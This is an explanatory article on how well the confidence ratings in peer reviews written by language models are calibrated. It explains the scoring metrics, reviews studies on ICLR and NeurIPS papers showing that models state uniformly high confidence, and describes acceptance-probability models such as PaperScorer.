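# Calibration and Separate Judgements in Peer Reviews Written by Language Models

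## What an automated review contains and what calibration means

In peer review, researchers examine a scientific paper by their peers before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do a version of this work. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates their first credible reviews of full manuscripts to around 2023. An automated reviewer is a system that uses one or more of these models to read a paper and write a review. Such systems are in regular use. The AI conference AAAI, for example, ran one on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*).

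Automated reviewers make mistakes, as human ones do, but they can still be useful. An editor who knows that four of a review's five objections are solid and the fifth is shaky can check the fifth and use the rest. If all five come in the same assured tone, the editor has to check everything or trust everything. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues more generally that two language models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one flags its likely errors by expressing less confidence in them.

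### The parts of a review

Much of the research on automated reviewing uses papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. ICLR publishes the reviews of all papers, including rejected ones, on the website OpenReview, so researchers have many human reviews to compare with automated ones.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) defines each field of an ICLR review. In the written part, the reviewer summarises the paper's aim, approach and findings, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors questions. The reviewer then gives scores from 1 to 4 for soundness (whether the evidence and technical work support the claims), presentation (whether the paper is clear) and contribution (whether it adds knowledge that the community can use). A rating gives the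 overall recommendation. Reviewers chose among ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025, while the prompts in *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) give the 2026 values as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Average ratings from 2026 are therefore not directly comparable with those from the two earlier years.

The rating combines several judgements into one score. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide tells reviewers to answer four questions before making a recommendation: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is. A reviewer can have good evidence for one answer and be guessing at another.

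The weaknesses matter most to authors. A criticism is one objection to one aspect of the paper, and a single weakness paragraph often contains several. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 criticisms per review in the human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

The last number is the reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reproduces the ICLR scale, which is paraphrased below.

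| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer is not confident, and readers should give the review little weight. |
| 2 | The reviewer would defend the assessment, but has quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper or does not know some related work. Details such as the mathematics did not get a careful check. |
| 3 | The reviewer is fairly confident, but may have misunderstood some parts or may not know some related work. Again there was no careful check of details. |
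| 4 | The reviewer is confident but not certain. A misunderstanding or a gap in knowledge of related work is unlikely, though possible. |
| 5 | The reviewer is absolutely certain, knows the related work very well and has checked the mathematics and other details carefully. |

These levels are described in words rather than probabilities, and nobody has fixed how often a reviewer at level 4 should be right. Each level also combines understanding of the paper, knowledge of the literature and checking of details, so no level fits a reviewer who verified every equation in an unfamiliar field. The wording also differs between venues. In OpenReview's *default review form*, level 5 means that the reviewer is certain and familiar with the literature, with no mention of checking details. The biggest difficulty for an editor is that one number covers the whole review, so a single 4 may apply to both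 a well-founded objection to the statistics and a hunch about novelty.

Level 5 partly means that the reviewer checked the mathematics. A further difficulty is that a language model can output a 5 even if no step in the system around it checks mathematics.

### From paper to review

Sharma and colleagues gave the model a paper as a PDF file, along with a prompt (written instructions). Their ICLR prompt assigned the model the role of expert reviewer, included the conference's official guidelines, and listed ten fields to fill in, starting with the summary and ending with the rating and the confidence, each with its scale. It also required a fixed format so that a program could split the output into fields.

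The model then generates the review one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the paper, the prompt and everything it has already written. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. For a review made up of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps, where every factor also depends on the paper and the prompt:

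$$P(\text{review}) = P(w_1)\cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

The model generates the confidence number as it does any other token. The number comes last, after the criticisms it is supposed to assess, and no step checks how often similar criticisms proved right. Wu and colleagues describe systems that extend this procedure with extra training on human reviews, teams of models with divided tasks, reinforcement learning, or retrieval of related papers. These additions can give a system better grounds for what it writes, but they do not by themselves make its tone reflect how strong those grounds are.

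Models can easily sound sure of themselves, and training helps to make this so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that benchmark scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance whenever $p$ is above zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also report that the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, tend to damage calibration even where they improve accuracy. Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user. This is worrying when a model rates its confidence right after writing its own review.

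A human reviewer risks penalties that a model does not. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, if a model puts falsehoods into a review, the conference holds the person who submitted it responsible and may reject all of that person's own papers without review.

The form of a review guarantees little about how many errors it catches. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and gave the same papers to three models, with the same one-sentence instruction to write a referee report. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

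### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

Measuring confidence takes two inputs for each judgement $i$: the stated confidence $\hat p_i$, which is the probability the reviewer gives for being right, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the judgement proves right and 0 if it does not. A reviewer is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it states,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

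If a reviewer is calibrated, 70% of the criticisms it marks with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a collection of judgements, so a single criticism cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

Expected calibration error measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the $N$ judgements into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

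$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A score of zero means perfect calibration. The score depends on where one draws the boundaries between groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of boundaries.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

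$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. If a criticism has a true chance $q$ of being right and the reviewer states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest at $p = q$ and rises if the reviewer overstates or understates the chance.

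Discrimination is the ability to give right judgements higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right judgement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers. A value of 0.5 means the numbers do not separate right judgements from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

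An example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose three reviewers raise the same 100 criticisms, 84 of which are correct. This proportion is realistic because experts in the study by Kim and colleagues judged between 82% and 86% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro correct. The three reviewers differ only in the confidence they attach to the criticisms.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
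|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for all 100 | 0.11 | 0.147 | 0.50 |
| B | 84% for all 100 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% for 80, of which 76 are right; 40% for 20, of which 8 are right | 0 | 0.086 | 0.83 |

Reviewer A is overconfident by 0.95 − 0.84 = 0.11. Its Brier score is 0.84 × 0.05² + 0.16 × 0.95², or 0.147, and nearly all of that comes from the 16 wrong criticisms. Reviewer B has no calibration error, but it gives every criticism the same 84%, so an editor can't use its ratings to tell which criticisms to doubt. Anyone who knew the base rate could have assigned that number without reading the papers.

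Reviewer C is as well calibrated as B and far more useful. C is right in 76 of the 80 criticisms in its larger group (95%) and 8 of the 20 in its smaller group (40%). An editor with time to check 20 criticisms can pick those marked 40% and find 12 of the 16 errors. With B's numbers, the editor would have to pick 20 at random and would find about three errors. C could also withhold its 20 doubtful criticisms, which would reduce the share of errors in the rest from 16% to 5% but lose eight valid objections.

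The Brier score registers both kinds of merit. When all judgements in a group share the same stated confidence, and $\bar y$ is the overall share that are right, it splits exactly into three terms:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \bar y(1-\bar y) + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\bar y\bigr)^2$$

The first term, 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134, is the same for all three reviewers and is B's entire score. A's score adds a penalty of 0.11² = 0.012 for miscalibration. C's score subtracts 0.048 because its two groups differ in accuracy.

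A reviewer can also discriminate without being calibrated. Suppose C kept its two groups but stated 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 40%. The ranking would not change, so the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the calibration error would rise to 0.13 and the Brier score to 0.137, slightly worse than B's. An editor who knew that C's stated probabilities were too high could still use the ranking, but one who took "90%" at face value would trust criticisms that are wrong more often than right.

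If each of 20 criticisms has a 40% chance of being correct, the share that are correct will typically differ from 40% by about 11 percentage points through chance alone. Even a perfectly calibrated reviewer will therefore usually show some calibration error in a test of this size, and small differences between systems deserve little attention.

### Four yardsticks

Every formula above contains the outcome $y_i$. For a multiple-choice question, $y_i$ comes easily from the answer key. Reviews have no answer key, so researchers have used four substitutes.

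Human ratings and decisions are the easiest standard to obtain for checking a model's calibration. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, of which 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted for oral presentation. All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. None separated oral papers from posters, although the human ratings did, with medians of 6.5 for oral papers and 5.33 for posters. The models also used the scale differently. Gemini's median rating for rejected papers was 6, the same as GPT-5.4's and Claude's for accepted papers.

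Comparisons with human ratings and decisions can cover thousands of papers and expose gross failures. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers without human help, it rated almost every paper 6 or 7 regardless of quality. But these comparisons cannot establish whether the reasons in a review are true. Kim and colleagues point out that two reviews can reach the same rating through entirely different criticisms. The human decisions also depend a good deal on chance. In two trials at NeurIPS, a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

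In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours marking 2,960 criticisms from human and automated reviews of the 82 *Nature*-family papers. They decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged how significant it was, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. This marking gives each criticism the 1 or 0 that the calibration formulas need.

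The experts' verdicts are also noisy. When two experts independently marked 908 criticisms, they agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. Since experts call most criticisms correct, two people marking at random in the same proportions would agree on roughly 80%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, is only 0.28, while Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to such lopsided proportions, is 0.82. If a reviewer states 95% confidence and the experts find 90% of its criticisms correct, the five-point gap may be due to the experts' errors as much as the reviewer's. Expert marking is also slow and expensive, and it covers only the criticisms that somebody raised, so the data omit any fault that every reviewer overlooked.

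Planted errors fill that gap, because the experimenter knows what there was to find. Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers and made three altered copies of each. They planted 357 errors in all, ranging from subtle to blatant, in citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. They also kept a clean copy of each paper to count false positives, which are criticisms of faults the paper does not have. Without this check, a reviewer that objected to every sentence could get full marks. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers and acknowledges that this design does not measure false positives. Even a clean copy may contain mistakes of its own, so Zubeldia and colleagues had each objection to a clean copy judged separately and counted only the clearly false ones. For most systems, these made up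 less than 10% of the objections.

The planted errors are artificial, and the experimenter chooses how hard they are to find. In the psychology study, the models found nearly all of the first set, so the experimenter had to delete passages from the papers to make harder errors. The method also works only for faults that an experimenter can plant and locate. Zubeldia and colleagues exclude novelty, significance and missing controls from their claims because these generally have no clear right answer to compare with. Language models also did most of their scoring, and a human check of the detections covered one paper.

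The last yardstick, citations, does not depend on the opinions of a few reviewers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.568 between human review scores and citations for 126 papers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best of five automated methods, which scores papers in groups of five, reached 0.380. Much of that correlation remained after controlling for the human score, so the method's scores contained information about citations that the reviewers' average did not. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) found that the ratings of several openly available models matched later measures of impact, including citations, better than they matched human ratings. Their correlation with human ratings was only about 0.15. A system can therefore look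 poor on one measure and passable on another, and in the *Comparative Evaluation* study the five methods ranked in a different order on each of three measures: human scores, citations and acceptance decisions.

Citations take years to accumulate, and a paper can attract them through a fashionable topic or well-known authors as well as through good work. The comparison with human reviewers is also probably unfair, since high human scores get a paper accepted and acceptance brings it readers. A citation count also applies to the whole paper. It may be relevant to a rating, but it cannot supply the $y_i$ for a single criticism, because a paper with a serious statistical error can be cited a thousand times.

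## The confidence ratings that models give their own reviews

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez prompted their three models to rate their confidence on ICLR's five-level scale and supplied the official description of each level. Some of the descriptions suit human reviewers better than models. Level 1 is for reviewers who cannot assess the paper and have alerted the conference's area chairs, but a model answering a single prompt cannot alert them. Level 5 requires close familiarity with related work, but the researchers had switched off search and browsing, so the models could draw only on the paper and what they had learned in training.

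Akella and colleagues used a confidence scale of 1 to 10 with no descriptions of the levels. Their answer format also put the confidence field first, before the review text and the rating. A model that fills in the fields in this order states its confidence in a review it has not yet written, unless it has reasoned about the paper beforehand.

Neither prompt gives the model anything to measure. The number could still be informative if training taught the model to report an internal estimate of its reliability. But training data contain many texts in which people rate their own confidence, and a model can learn to produce similar numbers without such an estimate. Akella and colleagues note that a stated number reflects whatever the model has learned to associate with the word "confidence". They distinguish it from token probabilities, which researchers read directly from the model's computations.

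*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) collected human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. The most common confidence rating was 4, given in 46% of reviews, while 42% gave 3 or below. Researchers often run models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At that setting, a model that imitated reviewers by learning only how often each rating appears would give every paper a 4.

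### Nine models and 28,033 papers

Akella and colleagues gathered 28,033 papers, mostly ICLR and NeurIPS submissions from 2017 to 2023, and had nine models with publicly available weights review the full texts. Five of the models also judged the ideas from the title, keywords and abstract alone. For each review, the researchers compared the model's confidence with its error, the distance between its rating and the median human rating. They treated an error of up to one point as acceptable, since human reviewers differ by about that much. A well-calibrated model's confidence would be high mainly when its error was within one point, and lower when the error was larger.

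The models' average ratings ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, while the median human ratings were mostly between 3 and 7. With the full text, the average error ranged from 2.1 points for gpt-oss-120b to 3.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models' confidence stayed around 8 or 9 out of 10 whether a rating was nearly right or far too high. The four models that reason step by step before answering showed no clear advantage.

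Errors were much larger on weak papers. The models missed by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average where humans gave a rating of 3 or less, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 where humans gave 7 or more. The small errors on good papers do not by themselves show that the models can recognise them, because a program that rated every paper 8 would show the same pattern. It would miss by at least five points in the first group and at most two in the second.

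Human medians are an imperfect standard, but their noise is too small to explain errors of this size. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed about 6,000 ratings from NeurIPS 2014, also on a ten-point scale. They split the variance of the ratings into 1.28 for the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, 0.24 for the general leniency or severity of each reviewer, and 1.27 for a reviewer's personal opinion of the particular paper. Suppose a reviewer knew the shared quality exactly. The average of three human ratings would still differ from it by chance, with a standard deviation of

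$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 + 1.27}{3}} \approx 0.71$$

That corresponds to an average error of just under 0.6 points. The best of the nine models had an average error more than three times as large.

The models' stated confidence depended partly on how much of a paper they were given. With only the abstract, their confidence ratings ranged from about 5 to 10, and some models gave a fair number below 6. With the full text, nearly all confidence ratings were between 7 and 10. Accuracy improved less than this rise in confidence suggested. Of the five models that did both tasks, four had somewhat smaller errors with the full text, but Llama 3.3 70B's average error grew from 2.8 to 3.4 points. In the abstract-only task, ratings given with lower confidence were not reliably less accurate.

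A better prompt can reduce the error. In a follow-up with two models, Akella and colleagues added instructions that most papers belong between 4 and 7 and only 5% deserve 8 or more, and they also let the models reason for longer. The average error fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2.8 to 1.8 for Qwen3-Next. But a model that is told where the average lies can get closer to it without judging any paper better. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, found this when they ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. A prompt that told the model to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided cut its average overrating from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

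### Models compared with human reviewers

Żurawicki and colleagues compared five models' confidence ratings with those of the human reviewers of the same papers. They generated 11,000 reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025, using an extended prompt and a more concise one. The table gives the percentage of reviews at each confidence level, with the extended prompt first and the concise prompt second.

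| Reviewer | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 8.8 | 33.2 | 46.0 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 99.0 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 16.8 / 3.1 | 83.2 / 96.2 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 27.2 | 96.7 / 72.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 77.0 / 80.5 | 22.9 / 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.5 / 0.2 | 61.4 / 22.2 | 34.9 / 77.4 |

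DeepSeek behaves almost exactly like the pure imitator described above. OpenReviewer's developers trained it further on real conference reviews, and its ratings of papers closely follow the human distribution. However, it almost never gives a confidence rating of 3, which appears in a third of human reviews. That would make sense if few of its training reviews came from unconfident reviewers.

On average, every model rated its confidence higher than the median human reviewer did, under both prompts. The concise prompt widened this gap for some models and narrowed it for others. On ICLR papers, it raised Qwen's gap from 0.50 to 1.12 levels and lowered GPT-5's from 0.28 to 0.04. Switching to the concise prompt would change Qwen's ratings on the same papers from mostly "confident" to mostly "absolutely certain".

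The two prompts also changed the ratings themselves. GPT-5 was fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha between its ratings under the two prompts of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). For the other four models, alpha was near zero or negative. If a model gives the same paper two very different ratings, at least one is wrong, but these models mostly gave both a confidence of 4 or 5. This is a sign of overconfidence that doesn't depend on the human reviewers being right, though a rough one, because a prompt that raises all of a model's ratings by the same amount also lowers alpha.

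Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models reported confidence 0.3 to 0.8 levels higher than human reviewers did, and two Qwen models were more than a full level higher on ICLR papers. The models' ratings of the papers varied much more. Llama 3.3 70B overrated papers by 1.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the conference, whereas GPT-5.4 rated papers 0.45 points below the human average for ICLR 2023 and 0.54 below for ICLR 2025. As Li and colleagues note, models with conservative ratings may still express more confidence than humans, so a harsh review is not evidence that the model has low confidence in its judgement.

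The choice of papers may explain part of GPT-5.4's harshness. Li and colleagues drew equally on oral presentations, spotlights, posters and rejections from ICLR 2025, so about three quarters of the papers had been accepted. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that GPT-5.4 gave significantly lower ratings than human reviewers only to oral papers, with no significant difference for posters or rejected papers.

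The same study of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions found that models use a narrower part of the rating scale than humans do. Human ratings ran from 0 to 10, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 never gave a 0 or a 10. This is weak evidence by itself, because each paper had several human reviews but only one from each model, and extreme ratings are rare among humans too. In the PRAIB data, ratings of 1 and 10 together make up about 1% of human ratings. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives a clearer example from two other models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear accepts. Both models, using only the text, gave each group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

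Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez asked for confidence ratings in their prompt but report no results for them. Qin and colleagues report confidence results for all ten of their DeepSeek prompts. One prompt told the model to review as a domain expert, and another told it to review under time pressure. The confidence scale depends on knowledge of the literature and careful checking, so these instructions should affect it, but they changed average confidence by only 0.015 levels. Across all ten prompts, average confidence varied by 0.03 levels, while the average paper rating varied by 1.4 points. The rank correlation between DeepSeek's confidence and human reviewers' confidence on the same paper was never above 0.05.

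Closeness to human confidence doesn't show that a model has assessed anything, because a constant rating can be just as close. They found that DeepSeek's confidence differed from an individual human reviewer's by 0.61 levels on average, less than the 0.78 by which two human reviewers of the same paper differed. But with the human percentages in the table above, a program that always printed 4 would differ from a random human reviewer by an average of 0.64 levels, while two random human reviewers would differ by 0.88.

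### What the confidence gap can establish

A model should be more confident than a human reviewer if it is right more often. The experts in the study by Kim and colleagues judged most of the models' criticisms correct, so "confident, but not certain" may be a fair description of a typical criticism. A less accurate model could match human confidence exactly and still be badly calibrated. Żurawicki and colleagues call GPT-5's confidence under the concise prompt "arguably better calibrated", but they showed only that it was closer to human confidence. They did not test whether the reviews GPT-5 gave a confidence rating of 3 were worse than those it gave a 4.

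Measuring calibration requires the accuracy at each confidence level. PRAIB and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* report only the gap between model and human confidence. Qin and colleagues also compare the two, and they say that calibration would need a separate evaluation. Akella and colleagues come closer by plotting each model's confidence against its error, but they do not report accuracy by confidence level, and their prompt did not define a confidence rating of 8 out of 10 as an 80% probability. They also measure error as the distance from a human rating, which can't show whether the review's criticisms were true.

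The distribution of confidence ratings does, however, set a limit on discrimination. Suppose a model uses two confidence levels, a share $s$ of its reviews have the lower one, and a share $w$ of its reviews are wrong, with $s$ no larger than $w$. In the best case, every low-confidence review is wrong. A random wrong review then has lower confidence than a random right one with probability $s/w$, and otherwise the two tie. AUROC, which counts ties as half, therefore cannot exceed

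$$\frac{s}{w} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{s}{w}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2w}$$

Under the extended prompt, only 1% of DeepSeek's ratings were lower than its usual one. If half of its reviews were wrong by some standard, these ratings could achieve an AUROC of at most 0.51, barely above the 0.5 of a constant rating. GPT-5 under the concise prompt gave 27.2% of papers a 3, so it could reach 0.77 on the same assumption, though its actual AUROC is unknown. Calibration isn't limited in this way, since even a constant rating can be calibrated.

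*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compared confidence with error in a related task. Models from three providers marked 153 student assignments under 27 configurations and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Claude's confidence averaged 60.1, GPT's 76.5 and Gemini's 87.9, and none varied much around its average. Claude's confidence had no correlation with the size of its marking errors. For Gemini and GPT the correlations were small but positive, at 0.049 and 0.113, so higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. The researchers excluded the confidence ratings from the rest of their analysis as uninformative. Marking resembles reviewing in that a model reduces a long piece of work to one number, although student assignments are probably easier to judge than new research.

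Models rate their confidence better on exam questions than in reviews. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that answers with higher stated confidence were usually more accurate on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, though the confidence was still too high. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, all eight models were overconfident. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by between 10.1 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 5, and 59.6 points. These models seem able to tell some of their good answers from their bad ones, so the flat confidence ratings in reviews are probably not due to a general inability to express doubt. The difference may arise because an exam question has one answer, so developers can train a model on whether it was right, while a review combines many judgements that mostly never get marked right or wrong. However, the studies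 also used different models and prompts.

None of these comparisons includes a model released after May 2026. Even the October 2026 study by Qin and colleagues used older models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may well discriminate better, and testing them would not be difficult, since it would require only a set of their reviews with confidence ratings and expert verdicts on what the reviews say.

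### How informative human confidence is

Human confidence is a sensible benchmark only if it carries information. The best evidence that it does comes from *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), which measured how closely pairs of reviewers agreed about the same ICLR 2023 paper. The correlation between their ratings rose from 0.24 at confidence level 2 to 0.49 at level 5. If we treat the correlation as the share of variance that reflects a common view of the paper, the rest of the variance is about three times that share at level 2 and about equal to it at level 5. A confident human review therefore seems to give an editor considerably more information than an unconfident one, although only 10% of reviewers chose level 5.

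This is evidence of agreement, not accuracy. Two specialists may agree because both are right, or because they share the tastes of their field. Other studies are even further from testing accuracy. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) finds that reviewers with low confidence write more about clarity and those with high confidence write more about soundness, which fits the idea that reviewers lose confidence when they cannot follow a paper. *Paper Copilot* (2025) finds that confidence has little bearing on ICLR decisions once the rating is taken into account. None of these studies checks whether confident human reviewers' criticisms are more often correct, and this has not been tested for models either.

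Human confidence is also linked to severity. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that ICLR reviewers with low confidence tend to be more lenient and those with high confidence tougher. Zahorodnii and colleagues likewise found that better-rated papers received less confident reviews on average. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, Cortes and Lawrence saw signs that late reviews were shorter, more generous and less confident, perhaps because the reviewers were rushed. Editors who are used to human reviews may therefore take high confidence as a sign that the reviewer has found a definite problem. The nine models in Akella and colleagues' study routinely combined high confidence with generous ratings, so interpreting their confidence this way would mislead an editor.

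## Uncertainty measured from a model's outputs

Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty without asking the model. They can read the probabilities it computes for its possible answers, run it repeatedly to see whether the answer changes, or compare its answer with those of other models. These methods don't depend on what the model has learned to write about its own confidence, but they can miss errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer with high probability on every run, and other models can share its mistake.

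### Acceptance probabilities from single words

If a model's whole answer is one word, the probability it computes for that word directly measures how strongly it favours the answer. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, used this to predict whether a conference accepted a paper. They trained models to read a paper $x$ and answer "Accept" or "Reject", each of which is a single token for these models. The acceptance probability is the share of "Accept" in the two:

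$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{P(\text{Accept} \mid x)}{P(\text{Accept} \mid x) + P(\text{Reject} \mid x)}$$

If a model gives 0.54 to "Accept", 0.36 to "Reject" and 0.10 to everything else, the acceptance probability is 0.54/0.90, or 60%. After training, almost all the probability falls on the two words, so the division changes little.

A model's uncertainty about a written criticism is much harder to measure from token probabilities. A model can phrase one objection in thousands of ways, and each wording has a tiny probability whether or not the objection is right. The token probabilities of a sentence therefore reflect how predictable its wording is much more than whether it is true. PaperScorer avoids this problem by giving only a verdict on the whole paper, with no reasons.

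Konan and colleagues trained two kinds of model with 7 billion parameters each, one that takes a paper's text as input and one that takes screenshots of its pages. One dataset has 24,888 ICLR papers with official decisions. The other has 83,656 machine learning papers from the preprint server arXiv, which does not record decisions. They counted an arXiv paper as accepted if its title appeared in a conference's proceedings, and as rejected if it used the conference's template but did not appear there. These rejections are less reliable, since authors can use a template without submitting the paper.

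A model can do well at this task by using clues to the outcome that are unrelated to the research. In an older dataset that Konan and colleagues checked, all the accepted papers showed their authors' names, but only 0.6% of the rejected ones did. Konan and colleagues removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements and code links from their own data. They also left out ICLR 2024, because only the final versions of its accepted papers were available and the page layout still revealed the decision without the names.

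Both datasets are half accepted and half rejected papers. Models trained at the natural acceptance rate learned to answer "Reject" too often. On ICLR papers, a text model trained this way recognised accepted papers 34.5 percentage points less often than rejected ones, and balanced training cut this gap to 6.6 points. Balancing the test data also limits a program that always answers "Reject" to 50% accuracy.

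In the table below, AUROC measures how well each system ranks accepted papers above rejected ones. Each PaperScorer model was trained on data from the same source as the test papers.

| System | ICLR accuracy | ICLR AUROC | arXiv accuracy | arXiv AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 0.736 | 77.5% | 0.843 |
| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 0.721 | 74.2% | 0.815 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, page images | 65.6% | 0.672 | 62.4% | 0.653 |
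| Gemini 3.1 Pro, page images | 65.1% | 0.690 | 68.5% | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.5, page images | 63.4% | 0.692 | 68.3% | 0.743 |
| Jev, text | 63.4% | 0.682 | 60.6% | 0.659 |

Jev is a cheap model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns a probability instead of a written answer.

The 68.3% is less impressive given that a logistic regression on features such as paper length, the number of figure references and vocabulary reached 61.1% on ICLR papers. Length was its strongest predictor. Konan and colleagues also shrank all the pages of each paper into a single image. The underlying model could then read back only about 30% of the text, down from 80%, but accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. They suspect that the models rely partly on how a paper looks, though they cannot separate this effect from that of the text that remained readable.

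Accuracy also depended heavily on how human reviewers had rated the paper. PaperScorer did well on the lowest-rated and highest-rated papers, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well only on the lowest-rated. On papers in the middle, every system's accuracy was close to chance. Editors would most like a second opinion on these papers, although human committees probably disagree most about them too.

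### Calibrating the probabilities

The raw probabilities were mildly overconfident. Konan and colleagues corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds $\ell = \log P(\text{Accept}) - \log P(\text{Reject})$ by a constant $\tau$. They chose the $\tau$ that gave the highest probability to the actual decisions on a separate set of validation papers. A $\tau$ above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. With $\tau = 2$, for example, 90% becomes 75%, because halving the log-odds turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. Scaling keeps the papers in the same order, so it improves calibration without affecting discrimination.

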